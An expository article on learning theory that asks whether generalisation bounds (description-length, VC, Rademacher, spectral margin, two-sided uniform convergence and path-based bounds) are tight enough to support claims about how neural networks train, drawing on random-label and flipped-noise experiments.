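# Are generalisation bounds tight enough to support claims about how neural networks train?

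## What a bound says, and what a claim about training says

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit, valid with a stated probability, on how much worse a function fitted to data can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. The theory goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the late 1960s and 1970s and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. Researchers use bounds to argue that a network will do well on new data. Some also cite them to support claims about training itself, for instance that it favours simple functions, but a bound must meet a much higher standard to support claims of this kind.

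Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its training error is the share of training photographs it misclassifies. Its test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new photograph from the same source. Practitioners can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it on photographs they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, so a network with 1% training error and 6% test error has a gap of 5 percentage points, or 0.05.

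The usual training procedure is gradient descent. It starts from random parameters and computes the loss, a smooth measure of how far the network's answers are from the right ones. It then finds the small change to the parameters that lowers the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, the common variant, uses only a small batch of examples for each step.

A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways, just as infinitely many parabolas pass through two given points but only one straight line does. Any setting of the parameters that fits every training example is an interpolating solution. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, compares fitting such a network to solving a system with too few equations, where the solutions include the true rule but also functions that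 memorise the training examples and fail on everything else. The older remedies were to use fewer parameters, penalise large parameter values, or stop training before the fit became perfect, but networks trained without any of these often generalise well.

### The simplest bound

Fix one function before looking at any data. Each example then works like the toss of a biased coin: the function gets it wrong with a probability equal to its test error, and the training error is the share of wrong answers in n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far that share can stray. The probability that the training error falls short of the test error by more than ε is at most

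e^(−2nε²)

With 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, that is about 1 in 22,000.

A trained network does not meet the condition, because the training procedure picked it for its low error on the examples. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets ten heads, and anyone who sees only that person's tosses will think the coin is biased.

The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Write H for the set of functions that training could return and |H| for their number. The chance that any function in H has a gap above ε is then at most |H| · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

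gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the two-sided form, which also covers a test error below the training error and has 2|H| in place of |H|. The inequality holds for every function in H at once, a property that learning theorists call uniform convergence. It therefore holds for whichever function training returns, and nowhere does the derivation use the way in which training made its choice. It does use the assumption that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the new data. If the source changes, the guarantee lapses.

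A network with one million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is at most about 22.2 million. If it is trained on 50,000 examples, the size of the training set in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, then dividing by 2n = 100,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of about 14.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this limit on the gap is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. The choice of δ hardly matters, since ln(1/δ) is only about 3 for a 95% guarantee. Storing the parameters in 16 bits lowers the bound to about 10.5. With 32-bit parameters, lowering it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion training examples.

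A vacuous bound is not evidence that the network generalises badly. The bound has to hold for every function that the million parameters can express, including those that memorise the training data, and the trained network may generalise much better than the worst of them.

The bound can be improved somewhat for interpolating solutions. A function whose true error exceeds ε classifies n independent examples all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The same union bound then shows, as Zhao sets out, that with probability at least 1 − δ every function in H with no training errors has a true error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n. Removing the square root makes the bound tighter when the ratio is small, but for the million-parameter network the ratio is 444, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

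### Short descriptions and prior weights

The union bound charged every function in H the same price, but nothing in the argument requires that. Treat δ as a budget for failure and give each function h its own share of it, P(h) · δ, where the weights P(h) add up to no more than 1. The shares still sum to at most δ, and for each function the term ln|H| becomes ln(1/P(h)):

gap of h ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

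Equal weights of 1/|H| give the first formula again. The weights form a prior, a probability distribution over functions that is fixed without using the training data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states the result, often called the Occam's razor bound, for countable classes, which may be infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this bound from a single function to a probability distribution over functions.

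The quantity ln(1/P(h)) can also be read as a length. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) defines a description language as a rule that assigns each function a string of zeros and ones, whose length is the function's description length. If no string is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−length) sum to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior. With this prior, ln(1/P(h)) is the description length in bits times ln 2 (about 0.69). A function with a short description therefore gets a low limit on its gap, however many other functions are in the class.

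With 50,000 examples and a 95% guarantee, the limits come out as follows.

| Length of the description | As a file | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000,000 bits | 4 megabytes | 14.9 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 125 kilobytes | 2.6 |
| 144,000 bits | 18 kilobytes | 1.0 |
| 36,000 bits | 4.5 kilobytes | 0.5 |
| 1,440 bits | 180 bytes | 0.1 |

So a bound of 0.1 requires a network that can be described in about 1,400 bits, the uncompressed size of 45 of its million parameters. For an interpolating solution, the sharper formula allows about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, still a tiny fraction of the original 4 megabytes.

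Computing such a bound is easy. In Wilson's recipe, one trains the network with any optimiser, measures its training error and the size of the stored file in bits, and puts both numbers into the formula, with a small correction for marking where the description ends. The length of the shortest possible description, known as the Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed, but the size of any actual file gives an upper limit on it. The description may take the architecture as given if it was chosen without using the training examples.

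How tight a bound is depends heavily on the prior. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. Without further knowledge, it is reasonable to give all trees of the same depth equal weight. Someone who has reason to expect certain variables to matter can give more weight to trees that test them. The bound then tightens if the expectation fits the data and may loosen if it doesn't, but it is valid either way. Wilson stresses that the network and its optimiser need not use the prior. This freedom makes a low bound easier to get, but because the person evaluating the bound chooses the prior, the prior doesn't show what the training procedure is biased towards.

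### What people ask of a bound

People who call a bound good may mean that its value is close to the true error, that it changes in the right way as the training set grows, that it ranks better models above worse ones, or that it explains why the network works. A bound can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

A bound is usually called "tight" when it is close to the true value, but authors use the word differently. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) list seven things that a good theory of generalisation error should deliver. For quantitative agreement, they ask first that a bound be non-vacuous, which for them means below 100% error, and then that it be tight, meaning as close as possible to the true error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) instead set the threshold for "vacuous"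 at the error of random guessing. With ten equally common classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a bound of 93% would be vacuous by their definition but not by Valle-Pérez and Louis's. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues also define a much stronger property, uniform tightness, which requires a bound to be close to the true error for every combination of data source and learning algorithm. Most reports of a tight bound concern one network on one dataset.

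A bound can also be called "tight" when no better guarantee is possible from the same information. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) cites a proof by John Langford that nobody can improve the Occam's razor bound without information beyond the training error, the prior weight and the number of examples. A bound that is tight in this sense can still be vacuous for a particular network. From here on, "tight" without further comment means close to the true error or gap in the case at hand.

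The simple formula predicts the trend with more data passably well. For a fixed class, its value falls as one over the square root of n, so four times the data halves it. Measured test error also falls, often as a power of n, but Valle-Pérez and Louis report that the exponent depends on the dataset, which a fixed square root cannot reproduce. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) found that some bounds based on the size of the weights get even the direction wrong, increasing as the training set grows. Nagarajan considers such a failure more fundamental than missing a small effect of some training setting, and he would accept a ridiculously large bound if it rose and fell with the true gap.

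The simple formula is worst at ranking networks. It gives the same limit to every network with the same number of parameters, however well each performs, and a higher limit to any larger network, although larger networks often make fewer errors on new data. The description-length version can at least give different limits to two networks of equal size. Someone who only wants to pick the better of two models could use a bound with absurd values, as long as it ranked the models correctly.

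The hardest demand is explanation, and here it helps to compare bounds with the simplest method, which is to keep 10,000 labelled examples out of training and measure the finished network's error on them. The network was fixed before anyone looked at these examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. In the formula above, H has one member, so ln|H| is zero. With 95% confidence, the test error exceeds the measured error by no more than √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. When errors are rare, an exact binomial calculation gives a smaller margin, which is under half a point at a measured error of 5%. Using the held-out examples to choose the best of 100 saved versions of the network only widens the 1.2-point margin to just under 2 points, because ln|H| rises from zero to ln 100.

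Few bounds computed from training data come anywhere near this. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) therefore offers bounds from validation data, another name for held-out data, as "non-vacuous and numerically-tight" guarantees for deep learning. They are hard to fault as guarantees, but they don't explain why the network does well on new photographs; they show only that it did well on some other new photographs. Nagarajan makes this point and adds the condition that whoever explains a learner's success should have no more information than the learner had. He questions this condition at the end of his thesis, after getting precise estimates from unlabelled data. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) raises a different objection and calls the held-out estimate "essentially silent" as a theory. The estimate depends on every detail of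 the learned weights and the data, so it has to be recomputed for each new network and predicts nothing about the next one. Gastpar and colleagues also think a meaningful bound would predict how learning algorithms behave over a wide range of conditions.

Tightness alone does not make a bound explanatory, since the tightest guarantee available explains nothing. A bound computed from the training data is a better candidate for an explanation, because its value depends on a stated property of the network, such as having a short description. But that property may not be what causes the low error. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes by the flat boundary farthest from the nearest examples. One can prove a bound on its error that grows with the length of the learned weight vector, yet multiplying that vector by ten changes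 no prediction and therefore no error. The method and the data together determine the length during training, and the bound may then match the measured error well, but it stops matching once somebody rescales the weights afterwards.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) takes the more hopeful view in its title, and Wilson defends a similar one at length. His case rests on more than numerical closeness. Description-length bounds give an exact sense in which an enormous network can be simple, and they separate networks that have learned real structure from networks that have memorised random labels, because the latter do not compress. This explains how a network with more parameters than examples can carry any guarantee, but it leaves open how training produces a network that compresses.

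### Claims about the path, the endpoint and the function

Statements about "what training does" can concern different objects, and the evidence for one often has no bearing on another.

A claim about the path concerns the sequence of parameter settings that training passes through. Examples are claims about how fast the loss falls or which patterns the network learns first. A claim about the endpoint concerns the final parameters, for example that they are small or close to their initial values. A claim about the selected function concerns only what the trained network outputs for each input, including inputs that were not in the training data.

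Different training paths can lead to the same endpoint. On a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, gradient descent reaches that point by one route with large steps and by another with small ones. Different endpoints can also compute the same function, as when the weight vector is multiplied by ten. Zhao describes a case in which this matters. When a linear classifier trains on classes that a flat boundary can separate, under a common type of loss, its weights grow without limit while their direction settles down. The parameters therefore never converge, even though the predictions almost stop changing.

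Test error is a property of the function a network computes, but a bound is usually computed from the endpoint of training, because that is what the file contains. Two files that encode the same function may compress to different sizes and so give different bounds on the same true error, which means a bound can be loose without any fault in the network. A description-length bound does not depend on the path at all. If a network of 1,400 bits fits 50,000 examples, the formula gives the same limit whether the network was found by gradient descent, found by random search or typed in by a person, as long as the coding scheme was fixed beforehand. The kind of bound derived here therefore cannot support claims about the path, though bounds that take the training procedure as an input can bear on it.

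The bound guarantees that if a network fits the data and has a short description, then with high probability it will do nearly as well on new data. To explain deep learning, one must also show that gradient descent, on the kind of data people actually use, ends at networks with short descriptions. That is a factual claim about training, and the theorem gives no reason to believe it. The support has to come from compressing trained networks and seeing how small they get, or from separate mathematics about the optimiser. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the empirical claim that the solutions many machine-learning models reach on real datasets are highly compressible. According to Nagarajan, researchers usually run stochastic gradient descent, look for a desirable property in the resulting network, and prove that the property implies good generalisation, leaving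 optimisation theorists to explain why training produced it. Those theorists study this question under the name of implicit bias, the preference among equally good fits that comes from the optimiser, its starting point and the way the parameters encode the function.

The converse does not hold either, because a network can have a small gap without having a short description. Suppose a network has a million 32-bit parameters, drawn at random and left untrained. It was fixed before the data, so its gap is almost certainly close to zero, yet no program is likely to compress its 32 million random bits by any useful amount. Someone who observes that a trained network generalises therefore cannot conclude from the theorem that gradient descent prefers compressible functions. They would have to measure the network's compressed size, and then find out whether a different way of fitting the same data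 would have given a larger one. Wilson is confident in the bounds, but he calls it an open question why larger networks seem to end up more compressible than smaller ones.

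## Bounds that hold for a whole class of networks

The finite-class bound depends on the number of functions in H, which is a crude measure of what the class can do. Two parameter settings that give the same answer on every photograph still count as two, and if the parameters are real numbers instead of 32-bit approximations, the count is infinite. Classical learning theory therefore measures how flexibly the functions in a class can label a sample of data. The two standard measures of this flexibility are VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

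### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

VC dimension, which takes its name from Vapnik and Chervonenkis, applies to functions that answer yes or no. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, it contains a function that produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane, with yes on one side and no on the other, shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. If a class has VC dimension v, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in it satisfies

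gap ≤ √( C · (v + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where C is a fixed constant. VC dimension thus takes the place of ln|H|, and the bound is useful only when there are many times more examples than v.

A class with a very large VC dimension cannot have a useful bound of this kind. Suppose the class shatters a set of one million points, and the data source picks points from that set at random. For any 50,000 examples drawn, the class contains a function that labels all of them correctly and every other point wrongly. That function's gap is at least 95 percentage points, so a bound that covers every function in the class and every data source must be at least that large.

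Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs actually in the sample, so it can be lower when the data are easy. Take the n inputs, ignore their labels, and toss a coin for each to get t = +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class whose outputs, also +1 or −1, agree best with the tosses, and average the result over all possible tosses:

Rad(H) = average over tosses of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ tᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

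A single fixed function scores zero on average, because it agrees with half the tosses. A class that can reproduce any sequence of tosses scores 1. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give a standard bound in these terms, which for yes-or-no classification becomes

gap ≤ Rad(H) + 3 √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For a class that can fit any labels, the limit on the gap is therefore above 1, which is vacuous.

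Neural networks of ordinary size can fit any labels on their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on any n distinct points with d coordinates. Its units are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. The first layer projects the points onto a line, where they land in different places, and each unit switches on just before one of them. One can then choose the output weights in order along the line, because each unit affects only its own point and the points beyond it. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the networks the researchers trained.

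### Networks that fit random labels

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training might never find them. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes chosen at random. They then trained standard networks by stochastic gradient descent, with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks were smaller versions of two well-known image classifiers, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks with layers of 512 units. The results without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) were as follows.

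| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Random labels carry no information about new images, so test accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images whose pixels had been shuffled or replaced with noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

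The result nearly held on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Without retuning, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.2% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy.

Regularisation did not account for the difference between learning and memorising. Zhang and colleagues tried weight decay (which penalises large weights), dropout (which switches off random units during training) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the images). On CIFAR-10, weight decay and random cropping together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where removing all regularisation lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, though augmentation alone brought it back to 73.0%. Even 59.8% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so regularisation is not necessary for generalisation. It is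 not sufficient either, because the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay switched on. However, the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, so a penalty can block memorisation in some networks.

The two runs of each network share the architecture, the optimiser, its settings and the number of examples, and differ only in their labels. Any explanation based only on what the runs share predicts the same gap for both, yet the small Inception network's gap is about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. This rules out the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the architecture as explanations. It also rules out uniform stability, a limit on how much replacing one example can change the trained network's loss, because this limit must hold for any labels.

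*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment contradicts the defence that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple part of the class in practice. If it did, the gap between training and test error would be small on any labels. Random labels force the test error to be high, so the training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero.

The random-label experiment refutes the claim that gradient descent finds only simple functions, but it leaves open whether gradient descent finds a simple function when one fits the data. Training may end at a simple function when the labels follow a simple rule and at a complicated one when they don't. The description-length bound is compatible with this explanation, since networks that have memorised random labels do not compress.

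### Norms and margins

Theorists responded by sorting networks into smaller classes according to quantities computed from the trained network. These are usually norms, which measure the size of the weights, and margins, which measure how decisively the network classifies its training examples. A network in a small class then has a tighter bound, just as a network with a short description does.

A network that distinguishes ten classes computes ten scores and picks the class with the highest. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ every network and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

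test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · ln W / (γ n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Anyone who uses the bound can pick γ after training. A higher γ shrinks the second term but raises the first, because more examples then fall short of the threshold. The quantity ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the training inputs. If no input is longer than B, it is at most B√n, so for fixed R and γ the second term falls as one over the square root of n. W is the width of the widest layer, and because it enters only through its logarithm, the bound barely depends on the number of parameters as such.

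The trained weights enter through R, the spectral complexity:

R = ( ∏ ρᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖ ) · ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here Aᵢ is the matrix of weights in layer i and ‖Aᵢ‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The factor ρᵢ is the corresponding limit on stretching for the non-linear step that follows, and equals 1 for ReLU units. The product over layers therefore limits how far apart the network's outputs for two nearby inputs can be. It grows quickly with depth. For example, ten layers that each stretch by a factor of 2 give a product of 1,024.

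The second bracket measures how widely each layer spreads its weight across its units. Mᵢ is a reference matrix, often zero, that must be fixed in advance. The norm with subscript 2,1 adds up the lengths of the weight vectors feeding the layer's units. Dividing by the spectral norm gives a low value for a layer with a few active units and a high value for a layer with many units that respond to different things.

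Dividing R by the margin γ matters as much as R itself. Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles all the margins without changing any prediction. It also doubles the product in R, so if the reference matrices are zero, R/γ and the bound stay the same. Nagarajan points out that a margin bound without this normalisation would be invalid, because one could inflate the margins just by scaling up the weights.

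The proof adapts the union bound to an infinite class. Bartlett and colleagues build, layer by layer, a finite collection of networks such that every network with a limited R gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some member of the collection. An approximation error in one layer can grow by a factor of the spectral norm of each later layer. The logarithm of the collection's size then replaces ln|H| in the bound. Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of such networks, which shows that this kind of analysis cannot avoid the product of spectral norms, but does not show the same for the second bracket.

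They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels and compared the curves, rather than using the bound to produce a single figure for the test error. The product of spectral norms was much higher for random labels and closely tracked the gap between test and training error. It kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The normalised margins were much better on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10. They were about as poor on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes, as on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

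This is an advance on VC dimension, because the quantity in the bound now differs between networks that learn and networks that memorise. Bartlett and colleagues take their measurements to suggest that stochastic gradient descent selects functions whose complexity matches the difficulty of the task. The only evidence for this is the measurements, which cover one architecture and a few image collections, and the theorem adds no further support. They acknowledge that no analysis yet shows that stochastic gradient descent finds large margins on standard networks.

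A smaller norm does not always mean lower test error either. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet filter cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

### Bounds that rise as the error falls

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, contains the measurements in which norm-based bounds move in the wrong direction. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10.

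With n training examples, test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Behnam Neyshabur and others rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Four times as much data therefore divides the test error by about 1.8 and multiplies the bounds by at least about 2.6. The bounds rise because the norms in them outgrow the √n in the denominator. The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Older bounds based on the number of parameters do fall as the data grow. The newer bounds replaced that large constant with norms that increase during longer training on more data.

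Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the growth could be avoided. It persisted when they chose a larger γ. The distance between the weights learned from two independent training sets also grew, so using it instead of the distance from the starting point did not help. The problem was less severe with larger batches, so the bounds' failure depends on how the network is trained.

### A linear classifier with flipped noise

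Such failures might only mean that theorists had picked the wrong norms, so Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which no choice of class would help. Their example uses only a linear classifier, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates.

Each input has two parts. The first part has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. This part alone determines the label. The second part is Gaussian noise in D coordinates, where D is much larger than n. Each noise coordinate has variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise is close to 32.

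Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example. Each step adds y times the input to the weights. After n examples, the weights on the first part are 2nu, and the weights on the noise coordinates are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

On a new input, the first part contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y, which has the right sign. The new noise vector is independent of the old ones and, in so many dimensions, almost perpendicular to their sum. If D is 1,000 times n, the noise typically contributes about 1, with either sign, and the classifier gets about 4 in 100,000 new inputs wrong. On a training input, the sum includes that input's own noise vector, which adds about 32y, for a total near 36y.

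Suppose we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set and keep the first parts and the labels. The first part still contributes 4y, but the noise now contributes about −32y. The total is close to −28y, so the classifier gets every example in the flipped set wrong. But the flipped set was just as likely to be drawn as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

Uniform convergence bounds are usually two-sided, meaning they limit how far the test error can be above or below the error on the sample. Such a bound may fail on a set of datasets with total probability δ, but on every remaining dataset it must hold for every classifier that training would produce from any of the remaining datasets. The flipped datasets can't all be excluded, because every dataset is the flip of another. If δ is at most 1/4, some dataset remains along with its flip. The classifier learned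 from that dataset has almost no test error but an error of 1 on the flip, so the bound has to be close to 1. The theorem is that for any ε, if D is large enough, the true gap is at most ε and the tightest two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter claim that this holds even after taking the implicit bias of gradient descent into account "to the fullest extent possible". They mean that the class in their theorem contains only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs on typical datasets from this source, all of which have a test error below ε. Removing any more classifiers would exclude one whose error the bound is meant to limit. Knowing more about the optimiser, whether about norms, directions or anything else, therefore cannot make a two-sided bound useful in this example.

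Leroux and colleagues summarise the theorem differently, as proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning because such sets contain models that memorise noise. That is closer to the argument from random labels. The theorem covers only particular constructions, and its class contains no bad models.

### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether an ordinary network behaves in the same way by training one to classify points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1, and the label is the sphere on which a point lies. The network had a single hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units. They used training sets of between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, batches of 64 and the same stopping rule as on MNIST.

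Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). The equivalent of flipping the noise here is to move every training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and switch its label. Because the points are spread evenly over both spheres, the moved set is again as likely as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in the moved set, even with about 60,000 points. Plots show that this happens because the network's decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to take in the nearest point on the other sphere. The boundary stays between the spheres almost everywhere else.

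Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture from this that stochastic gradient descent finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations near the training data. The sphere experiment is direct evidence for this claim about the selected function in one synthetic task, but the claim remains a conjecture for networks trained on real images.

As Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge, the argument applies only to two-sided bounds, so it does not rule out a technique that is truly one-sided. It relies on a classifier that does well on new data and badly on the sample, which is no concern to someone who wants a guarantee. However, existing proof techniques control both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their constructions.

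### Bounding a stand-in for the network

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned function and apply it to a different function, a surrogate. The average gap of the learned function h then splits into three differences:

gap(h) = [test(h) − test(Q)] + [test(Q) − train(Q)] + [train(Q) − train(h)]

where Q is the surrogate, and test and train stand for the average errors. A good surrogate has a small gap that uniform convergence can control, and it behaves enough like h for other methods to control the remaining two differences.

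Their first example is linear regression with more coordinates than examples. The learned predictor is the smallest-norm predictor that fits the noisy training labels exactly. The surrogate is the smallest-norm predictor that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence holds for the surrogate under conditions that Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler introduced in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2019). Roughly, the inputs must vary weakly in a very large number of directions, so that the noise the learned predictor fits can spread across them without much harm to its predictions.

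In this example, Negrea and colleagues use the surrogate to show precisely which part of the generalisation uniform convergence can explain, but they do not obtain a new guarantee. They control the difference in test error with a result from the 2019 analysis, and the difference in training error tends to the variance of the noise rather than to zero. They first claimed a new error bound under slightly weaker conditions, but Tsigler pointed out a mistake, and the corrected version assumes the same conditions as the earlier work.

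The second example is closer to the flipped noise. Inputs are binary strings of length 2d, and the correct label depends on whether more than half the digits are ones. The learned classifier is always right except on the exact opposite of a training string, unless that opposite is also in the training set. Its test error is at most n/2^(2d), which is negligible, yet a two-sided uniform bound is near 1 because the set of opposites is as likely to be drawn as the training set. To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues replace the first k digits of every training string with random digits and average over the replacements.

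A surrogate that forgets a few digits is enough to restore a non-vacuous bound where direct uniform convergence cannot give one. With 1,000 strings of 100 digits, the formula limits the average gap to about 1.4 percentage points for k = 20 and about 0.001 for k = 30, although the true error is far smaller, below 10^(−26). Finding a surrogate for a real network is difficult. Both examples construct it using knowledge of the problem that a practitioner would not have, such as the labels without their noise.

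### Uniform convergence among functions that fit the data

Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro found a more direct fix: requiring the bound to cover only functions with zero error on the dataset at hand. The flipped example relies on a classifier that was learned from one dataset and has a large error on the other, so it is excluded. Learning theorists have long used this restriction, which also underlies the sharper finite-class formula for interpolating solutions.

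Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study linear regression with a fixed number of informative coordinates and a huge number of "junk" coordinates, each with a tiny variance. The labels contain noise with variance σ², so σ² is the lowest average squared error any predictor can achieve on new data. The smallest-norm predictor that fits the training set fits the noise using the junk coordinates. These coordinates have almost no effect on predictions for new inputs, and the test error approaches σ² as the number of training examples n grows, provided the total variance of the junk grows more slowly than n.

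Since the training error is zero, a bound that explains this success must approach σ² exactly. Zhou and colleagues first show that the standard approaches give much larger bounds. If the class contains every predictor whose norm is no larger than that of the learned one, the largest gap in the class grows without limit as the data increase. If the class contains only typical outputs of the algorithm, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's definition, the best two-sided bound is still at least 3σ². The reason is again a flip. A predictor trained with the junk reversed outputs the noise with its sign reversed, so on the original data it is off by twice the noise. Its average squared error there is 4σ², while its test error is σ², which leaves a gap of 3σ².

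The bound becomes exact in the limit when it covers only predictors that fit the data. Zhou and colleagues characterise the largest gap among all predictors with a given norm and zero training error, and for the smallest such norm it equals σ². They also obtain limits for predictors whose norm is low but not minimal. In this setting, a low norm and a perfect fit together guarantee generalisation, though neither does alone.

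*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended the result from this special arrangement of coordinates to linear regression with Gaussian data in general. Its bound covers the interpolating members of any class and depends on the Gaussian width of the class, the average distance the class extends in a random direction. The bound reproduces the 2019 benign-overfitting result for the smallest-norm predictor and confirms the prediction by Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro for predictors with nearly minimal norm. It also gives a new guarantee for the predictor with the smallest sum of absolute weights, a standard choice for finding solutions with few non-zero coordinates.

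These results go further than the surrogate does, since they show that a norm can explain, with the right constant and without a surrogate, why a model that fits noise succeeds. But they concern linear regression, mostly with Gaussian inputs, and Koehler and colleagues say only that norm-based bounds can explain such cases "at least in some settings". They don't imply a comparable theorem for deep networks. They do refute the general claim that uniform convergence cannot explain why a model that fits every training example does well, because the failure is specific to its two-sided form.

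### Bounds over the path that training takes

More recent work gives up the fixed class and limits the gap over a set that depends on the training data, typically the parameter settings that the optimiser visited during one run. Leroux and colleagues organise these data-dependent worst-case bounds around a common form:

largest gap along the path ≲ √( ( complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ) ) / n )

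The flip argument does not apply directly, because the bound compares each visited network only with the dataset that produced it. Restricting the comparison in this way requires the second term, which measures how strongly the path depends on the particular examples. This term is large for a path that memorises its dataset.

Early versions of the complexity term counted the small balls needed to cover the optimiser's path. Later, more refined versions use the path's fractal dimension, or connect the visited points with the shortest possible network of lines and sum the lengths, each raised to a chosen power. This sum is low when the optimiser spends most of its time in a few tight clusters. Unlike a description length, all of these quantities depend on the path, and in principle they can be computed from a record of training.

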